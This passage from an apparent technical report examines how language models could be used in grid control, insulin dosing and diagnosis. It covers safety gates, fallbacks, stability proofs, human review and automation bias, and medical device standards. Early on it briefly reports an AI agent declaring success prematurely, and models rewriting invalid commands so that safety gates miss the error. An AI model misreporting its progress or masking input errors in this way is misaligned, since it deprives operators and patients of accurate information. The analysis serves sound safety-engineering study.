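A gate enforces the rules that engineers have written, and few rules describe what the operator meant. If a model switches off the wrong one of two lightly loaded lines, it breaks no limit but may cut power to the crew that needed it. Wang's agent had this problem while trying to cancel magnetic noise. It repeatedly declared success too early and kept adjusting the same two settings until a person suggested a different approach. The filter could not catch these mistakes because it checks hardware limits, not whether an experiment makes sense.

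A model can also turn an invalid request into a valid command, so that the gate doesn't detect the error. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) examines 675 commands that five models issued to a smart lamp in response to misleading or malicious requests. The gate refused all 138 attempts to use a function without permission. But it refused only 11 percent of the commands that followed requests for out-of-range values, mainly because the models had already changed those values to permitted ones. For example, a model asked for a brightness of 200 would usually send 100.

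This is harmless for a lamp but could be dangerous for an insulin pump. If a doctor types 200 units instead of 20 and the model reduces this to the pump's limit of 30, the dose passes the gate. If the 200 had reached the gate unchanged, the gate would have rejected it and someone might have noticed the mistake. A safer design sends the doctor's original figure to the gate separately, or keeps the model out of the dose calculation, as in an insulin device that separates conversation from dosing.

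### Processes with no computable safe set

Engineers can write equations for how a car brakes, but not for what makes an alarm summary good or a diagnosis correct, so a gate has no safe set to enforce for those outputs.

Some physical processes are also too complex for a gate to work well. Hobbs and colleagues explain that methods for calculating a safe set in advance generally do not scale to systems with many variables, and may produce a set much smaller than the true one, so the gate rejects many harmless commands. Simulating the fallback during operation avoids this, but the predictions become less accurate further into the future. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise finds that what a Simplex gate can do depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the fallback can recover.

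### Nowhere safe to stop

Rejecting a command is safe only if the system stays safe afterward. Mehmood and colleagues note that a car can pull over and stop, but a group of fast aircraft must keep flying, for example in separate circles, while people decide what to do. In the transmission example, rejecting the proposal worked because both lines were below their ratings. If demand rises until the two lines carry 210 MW in total, each carries 105 MW and is overloaded. If the gate then rejects every proposal, both lines overheat.

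The fallback has to act in this case, for example by disconnecting at least 10 MW of demand. Even the original 150 MW is safe only with such a fallback. If lightning disconnects line A, line B has to carry the full 150 MW, and the fallback must remove 50 MW before line B overheats. Engineers can build and verify automatic disconnection, but it cuts off customers, so a grid company would want the model's proposals to be good enough that disconnection is rarely needed.

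When the gate rejects a plan, the system needs a fallback other than asking the model to try again. Du and Chan report that systems that return a rejected plan to the model with an explanation often run out of attempts before they get a valid one.

### Gates that answer too late

Simple checks add almost no delay. Yang measured about 15.6 milliseconds for a command and its reply, with or without the lamp's checks. Predicting the behaviour of a large grid or a group of aircraft takes much longer, and Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, warns that monitors which look ahead must still meet strict deadlines. Mehmood and colleagues therefore set a time limit. If the gate has not finished by then, the system rejects the proposal and uses the stored backup. This keeps the process safe, but if the gate is usually late, the backup will be in control most of the time.

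The language model's own delay is a separate problem. Suppose the model takes 40 seconds to recommend opening line A, and line C fails during that time. Opening line A was safe when the model started but is dangerous by the time the proposal arrives. The gate must therefore check each proposal against the latest measurements immediately before the command goes out.

### How good the gate has to be

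The gate and the fallback must meet the integrity requirement that the model cannot, and a worse model makes that requirement stricter. Suppose that any dangerous command that gets past the gate causes an accident, and that the company will tolerate one such accident in 2,000 years. If the model proposes one dangerous command in ten years, the gate needs safety integrity level (SIL) 2, the same as the pressure vessel's relief function.

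Suppose the model makes ten proposals a day and one in a hundred is dangerous. The gate then has to stop one every ten days. Since this is far more than once a year, the gate's limit is set in dangerous failures per hour. One accident in 2,000 years is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which requires SIL 3. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that run-time assurance is meant to add to confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it entirely. A supplier's update to the model can matter even if the gate stays the same, because it may change how often the gate has to act.

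### What nobody has proved about stability

A process can stay within its limits without settling down. A model could raise a generator's target one minute and lower it the next, and the power flow would keep swinging even though every change was within the gate's limits. Engineers call a control loop stable if it returns to its target, or close to it, after a disturbance.

Du and Chan's survey of September 2026 examines what engineers can prove when a language model chooses the settings of a fast, certified controller. They write the model's choice as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. Their argument needs two conditions. The fast loop must be input-to-state stable, which means that a limited disturbance can push it only a limited distance from its target. The model's error must also have a known bound, in the form

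P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

That is, for any error size ε, engineers must know an upper bound β(ε) on the probability that the model's error exceeds ε. If both conditions hold, the process should stay within some distance of its target. That distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between the model's decisions.

Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem". Control engineers can often establish the first condition, but no current method establishes the second for language models in general. A model can be confident and wrong, so its own probabilities do not measure its error rate. A gate limits the harm an error can do, but that does not guarantee that the process will settle as the model keeps changing the settings.

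In their survey, Du and Chan find almost no stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop. Researchers have rarely analysed what happens when a model switches a controller between modes, and they have studied networks even less, where a change that is sensible for one part may destabilise its neighbours. Existing benchmarks do not measure whether the whole loop stays stable when the model makes mistakes. According to the survey, the individual safety mechanisms already exist, and the main open problem is to combine them into one system with a proof that covers all of it. A grid company could therefore verify that its gate rejects any command that would overload a line, but it could not yet prove that the grid would settle after a long series of accepted commands.

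## Whether a human reviewer catches the model's mistakes

Automated checks cannot confirm that a diagnosis is right or that an alarm summary includes the alarm that mattered, so hospitals and control rooms usually leave those checks to a person. That person becomes part of the safety system, and anyone who relies on the review needs to know how often it misses a mistake.

### The reviewer's failure rate

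Suppose a model's advice is harmfully wrong with probability e, and the reviewer catches and corrects a share d of those errors. The rate of harmful error is the model's error rate times the chance that the reviewer misses the error:

e(1 − d)

If 2 percent of a model's outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of the errors leaves 0.2 percent of outputs wrong, and one who catches 40 percent leaves 1.2 percent. These figures are illustrative, though a 90 percent catch rate corresponds to a tenfold risk reduction, the upper limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets for an operator's response to an alarm.

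A more accurate model can make its reviewer less likely to catch mistakes. A doctor who reviews 20 recommendations a day from a model with a 2 percent error rate gets about two wrong ones in a five-day week. If a new version cuts the error rate to 0.5 percent, the doctor gets about one in two weeks and has less reason to look for it. If the doctor then catches only 40 percent of errors instead of 90 percent, the share of recommendations with a missed error rises from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, even though the model makes a quarter as many mistakes.

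Reviewers also make errors of their own. If f is the probability that a reviewer replaces good advice with something harmful, the total becomes

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces harm only if f, the share of good recommendations the reviewer wrongly overrides, is less than ed/(1 − e), where e is the model's error rate and d is the share of its errors the reviewer catches. If the model is wrong 2 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 90 percent of its errors, review does more harm than good once the reviewer wrongly overrides more than 1.8 percent of the good recommendations. If the reviewer catches 40 percent, the limit is 0.8 percent.

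### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians with unaltered advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those with flawed advice. Their overall scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9 and 73.3 percent, respectively.

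The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group was right on only about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. But every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the result combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the participants' baseline, which suggests that the harm is real.

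In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. The model, based on Llama 4 Scout, made enough errors that the researchers did not need to plant any. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent after they saw the model's answers. The paper gives enough counts to calculate how the physicians performed as reviewers.

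| Model's answer | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

The physicians ended with the right answer in 34 percent of the cases where the model was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 10 percent of the cases where it was right. The model alone was right in 87.5 percent of decisions. The model's advice made the physicians more accurate, but the final answers after their review were still less accurate than the model's own. These percentages do not carry over to patients, because the cases were exam questions and a wrong answer to one is not necessarily harmful.

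In 44 of the 92 cases with wrong advice, the physician was already wrong before seeing it, and the final answer was wrong in all 44. A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer is unlikely to correct the model's mistake. In the other 48 cases, the physician was right at first but changed to a wrong answer 17 times.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. It is therefore unlikely that physicians copied the chatbot's output wholesale, but the trial does not show whether they caught its errors. Accepting a rare wrong suggestion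 would change too few notes for this comparison to detect.

### Experience and loss of skill

Experience helps reviewers catch wrong advice, but not enough to make them dependable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent and 45.5 percent correctly. No language model wrote the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they attribute to a machine.

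Two smaller experiments had similar results. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, wrong advice about ear infections tended to mislead medical students most and doctors with at least 11 years' experience least. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases and found that seniority was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), though the sample was too small to estimate the size of that effect precisely.

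If experience protects against bad advice, a tool that keeps junior doctors from gaining experience will make the next generation of reviewers worse at catching mistakes. This worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that the studies seldom raised loss of skill and did not test it systematically over time. One study of intensive care, based on interviews and similar methods, suggested that more automation can make clinicians less able to notice and respond to a system's errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which fluent help from a model made people feel they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

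### Evidence from outside medicine

These trials all come from medicine. The nearest evidence for a grid control room concerns older automation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and monitoring tasks have both acted on a system's wrong advice and overlooked problems it did not flag. Researchers use the term automation bias for the general tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

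Omissions matter more than false statements in a control room, but the medical trials provide less evidence about them. Most of the trials showed doctors a wrong diagnosis, which they could at least recognise as odd, whereas an omission gives the reader nothing to notice. The detection rates from medicine are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often an operator reading alarm summaries would catch the model's mistakes.

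### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check the advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists time pressure as one factor that makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and the 2025 trial's registry entry on MedPath adds fatigue and financial incentives for speed. But time alone is not enough. The physicians in that trial had more than twelve minutes per case and still followed planted errors.

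Reviewers also need information that did not come from the model. In Chanda's study, physicians judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer. When their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The sources a model chooses are poor independent evidence, because a model that misreads a case will tend to retrieve material about the wrong disease. For an overloaded power line, independent information would be the meter reading and a power flow calculation by ordinary software. Whether a doctor can independently review the basis of a recommendation also matters in American law on medical software.

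Explanations of the model's advice do not reliably help reviewers catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance. However, the physicians in Chanda's study decided first and still ended up right in only a third of the cases where the model was wrong.

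Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit may be smaller for real errors, because researchers wrote the planted ones and the other models were unlikely to share them, whereas the nine models on Kohli's panel often made the same mistakes.

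The reviewer must also be free to reject the model's recommendations. A hospital that expects a doctor to clear 60 recommendations an hour, or asks for a written justification only when the doctor disagrees, makes it easier to agree. Reviewers also need regular practice without the tool, because someone who never diagnoses alone gradually loses the ability to form the independent opinion that the check depends on. There is little research on loss of skill, so this last condition rests mostly on common sense. Training in AI is often recommended, including in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, which adds that the safeguards it proposes still need testing in practice. The 2025 trial suggests that 20 hours of such training is not enough.

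### Alrich's rules for grid operators

In Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure*, the consultant Tom Alrich proposes rules for using models in infrastructure such as power grids. Under his rules, a model may advise but never make an operational decision, even by default when a person has not acted within a set number of minutes. If the person makes no decision, the model must not object. No company policy may require the person to accept the model's recommendation. Decisions that take milliseconds would stay with relays and other deterministic devices.

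The first rule works well under time pressure because of that exception. When a fault leaves no time for a person to respond, a relay acts without the model. The difficult decisions are the ones that take minutes. If a line is 20 degrees below its temperature limit and warming by 2 degrees a minute, the operator has ten minutes. Alrich's second rule still rightly prevents the model from taking over when that time runs out, but the verified fallback must then act before the line reaches its limit.

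The rule against objections is the weakest of the four. An operator may have made no decision because they were distracted, and silence would then be dangerous. Alrich wants to spare operators "peer pressure" from a language model, which is sensible because fluent arguments can be persuasive. A better rule would keep the model from arguing but let ordinary alarm software repeat the measurement, for example that line B is at 105 percent of its rating.

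An operator is allowed to reject the model's recommendation, but with eight minutes left may have no time to work out an alternative. Waiting also has consequences when a line is heating up. Grid companies can prepare and test alternatives in advance, so that an operator who distrusts the model has another plan to use.

### When the model is better than its reviewer

The case for human review depends on the reviewer knowing better than the model, at least when it matters. A study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026 casts doubt on this for diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's program, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without.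 On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the program scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain the method in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or program then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the physician or program asks for, and makes up a plausible result if the file does not mention a test. MAI-DxO is one language model playing five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another looks for evidence against the most likely one.

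If the doctor and the program make errors independently, these scores suggest that when exactly one of them is right, it is the program about 90 percent of the time in hard cases and about 82 percent in emergency cases. A doctor who always overruled the program when they disagreed would therefore do far more harm than good. Real reviewers should do better than this calculation implies, because reviewing a diagnosis is easier than finding one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may see at once that it fits.

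Several trials have failed to show that adding a doctor improves on the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which working with AI improved physicians' diagnoses, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians using AI again did not clearly outperform AI alone.

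Excluding models can therefore also harm patients. If the emergency results held in real hospitals, doctors working without the program would get 330 more diagnoses wrong in every 1,000 cases. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. Nobody knows how many of these people a model would save, but anyone who wants to keep models out of diagnosis has to weigh the harm models would cause against the harm from mistakes doctors would make without them.

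### How far the simulated results carry over

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the earlier version of Microsoft's study had barred physicians from using textbooks and other ordinary help. The 2026 version partly answers this objection, since using references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind. It did not include specialist teams. The 21 physicians in the earlier version were all generalists, who would normally refer such cases, so a hospital would be a fairer comparison.

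A more serious gap is that none of the 304 hard cases involved a healthy patient. Nori and colleagues acknowledge they could not measure how often the program finds disease where there is none. In a clinic where most headaches are harmless, a program that keeps looking for a rare cause could lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies for many people. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, but they are also simulations, and nobody learned whether any patient would have recovered sooner.

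In April 2026, a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported in *Science* that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one patient whose heart inflammation the model correctly traced to a history of lupus. The hospital had already treated these patients, so nobody acted on the model's advice. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models as a second opinion until prospective trials have been done. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients would talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them separately.

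Simulation is a reason to be cautious about the size of the model's advantage, but no longer a good reason to assume that doctors diagnose better. The results do not apply to power grids, where operators have different training and face a different kind of problem.

### Rare catastrophes and shared errors

Average accuracy treats all errors alike. Suppose a doctor gets 500 of 10,000 insulin doses wrong, one of them dangerously, while a model gets 100 wrong, ten of them dangerously. The model would have the higher accuracy even though it made ten times as many dangerous errors. In the earlier version of Microsoft's study, a diagnosis counted as correct if it scored at least 4 on a five-point scale. A score of 3 meant the right general category of disease with a major error, and a score of 1 meant that following the diagnosis would probably lead to harmful care, but both counted as wrong. Readers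 therefore cannot tell from the headline percentages whether the program or the physicians made the more dangerous mistakes.

This suggests giving the reviewer the narrower job of catching dangerous treatments. A generalist who diagnoses less accurately than the program may still notice that its proposed treatment would kill the patient if the diagnosis were wrong, and order a confirming test first. That catches the worst errors without replacing the program's diagnosis with a worse one. For insulin, a fixed, automatic limit on the dose can prevent some of these errors more reliably than a tired person.

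Shared errors are harder for a reviewer to deal with. If 1,000 hospitals each treat one patient with the same unusual combination of illnesses, and their doctors err independently 2 percent of the time, about 20 patients come to harm, and hardly ever more than 35. If all the hospitals use one model that has a 2 percent chance of getting this combination wrong, the average is still 20, but usually nobody comes to harm and occasionally all 1,000 do. For separate patients, a public health official might accept that trade, especially since the supplier can correct a shared error everywhere once somebody notices it. The trade is worse for a power grid, because ten control rooms that make the same mistake in the same hour can cause a blackout that none of them would have caused alone.

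Local reviewers protect against errors that a model repeats across sites only if they don't tend to make the same errors themselves. Doctors who have learned from the same model, or who read its explanation before forming an opinion, are likely to miss the same error in many hospitals at once.

### Who answers for the outcome

Having a doctor sign off on a decision makes someone answerable for it, which is a reason to keep a reviewer even where the review adds little accuracy. But it is unfair to hold a doctor responsible for errors that few people in the same position would catch. Under Thomas's principle that whoever creates a risk should control it, the hospital that sets the pace of review and the company that supplies the model should answer for much of what the doctor misses. The same applies when a doctor overrules the model's good advice because the hospital has given no guidance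 on when to trust it.

A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a model's mistakes can measure how often they do by planting errors in simulated cases that resemble their daily work. If the reviewers catch 29 independent errors in a row, the hospital can claim with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. The physicians in the trials so far would probably have missed an error within the first few cases.

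## How medical device standards apply to a language model

A company that sells a language model as part of a medical device must keep a file showing how it built the software, what could go wrong and what it did about it. Three standards cover most of this work: IEC 62304 for developing and maintaining the software, ISO 14971 for managing risk, and IEC 60601-1-10 for devices that monitor a patient and adjust the treatment automatically. All three were written before language models were used in medicine, but none of them excludes that use.

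### Which language models count as medical devices

Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, states in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model probably is one if a company develops, adapts or promotes it for a medical purpose. Device law can therefore apply to a model in a dosing app but not to the same model in a general-purpose chatbot.

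Products that summarise or explain are harder to classify. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 discussion of two such products. TORTUS, a scribe, is on the British market as a device that its maker has declared to be class I, the lowest risk class. Numan, an online clinic, presents its AI health coach as a wellness tool. Participants thought the coach might become a device once it interpreted a customer's own blood tests. They also felt that "You have this disease" was the output of a medical device and "You may have this disease" was not. The difference in wording is a weak test because a worried reader may act on either sentence. The participants wanted classification to depend on a product's actual function and risks.

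### Software safety classes

IEC 62304 applies to a summariser that counts as a device in the same way as it applies to other medical device software. AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition of the standard, tells companies to consider harm that software causes indirectly, for example when misleading information leads to the wrong treatment.

Under IEC 62304, a company puts its software in one of three classes, and the class determines how much work the company must do. Unlike IEC 61508, the standard sets no target failure rate. The table summarizes the rules in IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

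| Class | What a failure could lead to, given the safeguards outside the software | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation, or only an acceptable risk | Test the whole system against its requirements; record versions, results and known faults |
| B | An unacceptable risk of non-serious injury | Also divide the software into units, verify them, and test them together |
| C | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | Also document a detailed design for every unit and interface, and ensure that any separation between parts is effective |

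LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* explains that software starts in class C, the highest, and that the company has to justify anything lower. The company can't justify a lower class by arguing that failures are rare. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, quotes the rule that "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1," and adds that manufacturers tend to overlook that it applies only to choosing the class. When choosing a class for a language model, the company must therefore assume that the model will at some point write the wrong dose, and work out what would happen next.

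Raising a language model's accuracy from 95 to 99.9 percent does not change its safety class, but adding a safeguard outside the model can lower it. Before 2015, that safeguard had to be hardware, but the IEC now also accepts independent software and healthcare procedures.

Suppose a model suggests insulin doses for a patient, and a separate program checks them and rejects any that could seriously harm that patient. The model might then drop to class B or even A. The checking program would be in class C, but it is short, and engineers know how to design and verify such a program to that standard. If it only rejects doses above 30 units, and 10 units could make the patient unconscious, the model stays in class C.

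A doctor's review is a poor basis for lowering the class, though a company might also count it as the outside safeguard because it is a healthcare procedure. In the trials where physicians received wrong advice, they often failed to correct it.

A language model can't directly meet the class C design requirement, because the company would have to document each unit in enough detail for someone to implement it correctly, and nobody can do that for billions of trained weights. Class B requires companies to identify the defects typical of their programming technology and document evidence that these do not contribute to an unacceptable risk. For a language model, those defects would have to include hallucination and prompt injection.

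IEC 62304 does not cover validating the finished device, even when the device is only software, so a company that fully complies with the standard still has to show separately that patients are treated safely when they or their doctors use the device.

The current text is the 2006 edition with its 2015 amendment. The first committee draft of the second edition drew almost 1,500 comments in 2025, and the Johner Institute expects publication around 2029. The new edition would cover all health software, including fitness apps. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, the July 2026 working draft puts its advice on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. A separate testing standard may come sooner. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) invited public comments on a draft of IEC 63450 between July and September 2026.

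### Software of unknown provenance

Most device companies will buy or download a model rather than train one. IEC 62304 has a category for such parts, called software of unknown provenance (SOUP). It covers software that is already generally available and was not developed for medical devices, as well as older software without adequate development records. *SOUP IEC 62304 Compliance Guide for Medical Device Manufacturers* (Chen, 2026) gives operating systems, hardware drivers and encryption modules as examples. The MHRA expects many open-source language models to count as SOUP when a company builds them into a device.

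The category spares the company from documenting the design of code it did not write. In return, the company must take on other duties, which grow with the safety class. It has to:

- identify the item, its supplier and its exact version
- state what the device needs the item to do
- state what hardware and software the item needs to run
- check the supplier's published faults for any that could cause harm

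A language model can satisfy the first three. Its supplier can give it a version number, and the insulin company can write a narrow requirement, such as that every glucose reading must appear unchanged in the summary. The list of faults is more difficult. A database supplier can report that a certain query returns wrong results in a certain version, whereas a language model supplier can report that the model sometimes invents facts. The company can't tell from that which readings the model will get wrong, so it has to find out through its own tests.

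The MHRA acknowledged in 2023 that compliance "may prove troublesome" because the model's documentation may not exist or the device company may not have it. It gave no exemption for missing documentation.

Under the standard, a complete medical software system also cannot be SOUP, so a company that sells somebody else's chatbot under its own name as a dosing adviser is responsible for the whole product. In most devices, the bought-in parts do general work such as storing data, while the company's own code makes the medical decisions. If a language model chooses the dose, the product's most dangerous task depends on its most poorly documented part. The SOUP rules permit this, but following them produces very little of the evidence the company would need to justify it.

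### One misreported glucose reading

Companies that follow ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019, trace how a fault could lead to someone being hurt and interrupt that sequence of events. Suppose a language model in an app reports glucose sensor readings to people with type 2 diabetes. It might tell a patient that their blood sugar is 14.2 millimoles per litre when it is actually 4.2, near the bottom of the normal range.

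| Term | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A false glucose figure |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose someone to the hazard | The patient believes the figure and prepares to inject insulin |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health | Unconsciousness, possibly death |
| Risk control | A measure that reduces the risk | Ordinary code copies the figure from the sensor |
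| Residual risk | The risk that remains afterwards | The sensor itself is wrong, or the model calls a normal reading "high" |

Severity is the easier part of the risk to estimate. If each unit of insulin lowers this patient's blood sugar by 2 mmol/L, bringing a reading of 14.2 down to a target of 6.2 takes 4 units. That dose is enough to lower the patient's blood sugar by 8 mmol/L, which is almost twice its true level.

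The other half is probability, which here is the product of three numbers: how often the model makes this mistake, how often the patient acts on it, and how often the unneeded dose does serious harm. Suppose 100,000 patients each check four readings a day, for a total of 146 million readings a year. Suppose also that half of those who see a false high reading inject insulin, and a tenth of those come to serious harm. If the model makes this mistake on one reading in 10,000, about 730 people a year are seriously harmed. If it makes the mistake on one in a million, about 7 are. The company's judgement about whether the risk is acceptable therefore depends on the model's actual error rate.

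Supporting the first rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 failure-free tests, and supporting the second would take 3 million. A computer could run 3 million simulated readings, but they would have to resemble the model's inputs in actual use. For example, the model might write 14.2 only when an old letter in the patient's record mentions that figure. A simulation without such letters would never reveal the fault, and a patient with such a letter on record might get the same false reading every morning. The other two numbers depend on how patients behave, which the company can learn only by studying them.

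Participants in the MHRA workshop raised the same concern. An error rate that looks low before a product goes on sale can still put many patients at risk once it is in wide use.

When a company can't estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and choose controls based on those. The standard ranks safer design as the best control. Here, that means code copies the sensor's figure to the screen and the model never writes it. Protective measures rank second, such as a program that compares every number in the model's text with the sensor's record, or a low-glucose alarm that works without the model. Warnings rank last. The workshop's participants thought disclaimers alone didn't protect patients enough, and after the first week patients would probably stop reading a line telling them to check their sensor.

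Once code copies the figure, the company no longer has to know how often the model gets digits wrong, but it still has to deal with the words around the number. A model that writes "your sugar is high, consider a correction" beside a correct reading of 4.2 could cause the same injury, and a program that only compares numbers would not catch the error.

How bad an error is also depends on who reads it. A false 14.2 causes some worry for a patient who treats diabetes with diet alone, and perhaps leads them to eat less at lunch. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes having models help draft risk files, points out that the same technical failure in an infusion pump can matter more or less depending on the patient and the clinical setting.

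Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt's *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* explains that European law expects a company to define the intended use first and then work forward through the risks. This is awkward for a general-purpose model, which will answer any question and so has no natural limit on its use. An insulin company can set a limit by having the model explain readings and refuse everything else, but then the company needs to test the refusals too.

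### Devices that measure and dose by themselves

An automated insulin system reads a sensor, calculates a dose and delivers it without human approval. IEC 60601-1-10 applies to controllers of this kind, and IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the final draft of the standard's latest amendment, gives blood glucose as an example of what such a device may measure. The standard does not cover a model that suggests a dose, because the patient has to inject it.

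Some safety functions also come under the standard for closed-loop controllers. A device that only stops an opioid infusion when the patient's oxygen level drops is an interlock, but if it also restarts the infusion when oxygen recovers, it is a closed-loop controller. A gate that halts an insulin pump could therefore come under the standard just because it also switches the pump back on.

The standard does not prescribe an algorithm. IEC (2020) lists adaptive, fuzzy and neural-network controllers among the types it covers, so a language model is not ruled out for being a neural network. But the manufacturer has to do several things that are difficult with one:

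- explain the controller's theory of operation in the technical description
- describe how responses vary between patients and within the same patient
- justify any mathematical model of the patient, including its uncertainty
- log the target, the measurement and the controller's output
- validate the controller for its intended use

Logging is easy, and the studies in patients are the same for any controller. The serious obstacle is the theory of operation. An engineer can use a conventional controller's equation to predict how the dose will change if blood sugar rises by 1 mmol/L. With a language model, the engineer can only find out by running it, and the result may depend on the wording of a note.

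*Managing Risk in Automated Medical Device Control Systems*, a summary by the testing company Intertek, adds that the device needs stable and predictable responses, validated sensor inputs, limits on its output and safe operation during faults. A gate can impose the limits, and a fallback can cover the faults, for example by returning an insulin pump to a fixed background rate when the model stops responding. Neither makes the model's behaviour stable within the limits, and Du and Chan found no general method for bounding a model's errors tightly enough to prove that it is stable.

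A language model could fit the standard more easily if it proposed the controller's target instead of calculating doses. The standard calls this target the command variable, and the 2020 amendment allows it to be a range or a clinical protocol. A model could read the patient's messages and propose a higher target on a day of heavy exercise. A gate would confine the target to a safe range, and a conventional controller would calculate every dose. The company would still have to show that patients remain safe if the model always picks the worst permitted target, but that analysis would involve a known controller and a handful of numbers.

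Simulated patients can supply much of that evidence if the manufacturer justifies relying on the simulation. The 50,000 simulated insulin doses that would support a SIL 1 claim would be weak evidence if the simulation left out events such as skipped meals.

These requirements may change. IEC's project notice *Medical electrical equipment* records that a second edition was registered in January 2026, and a working group has since prepared a draft. Until the second edition is published, the 2007 edition applies with its 2013 and 2020 amendments.

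### A model that its supplier can change

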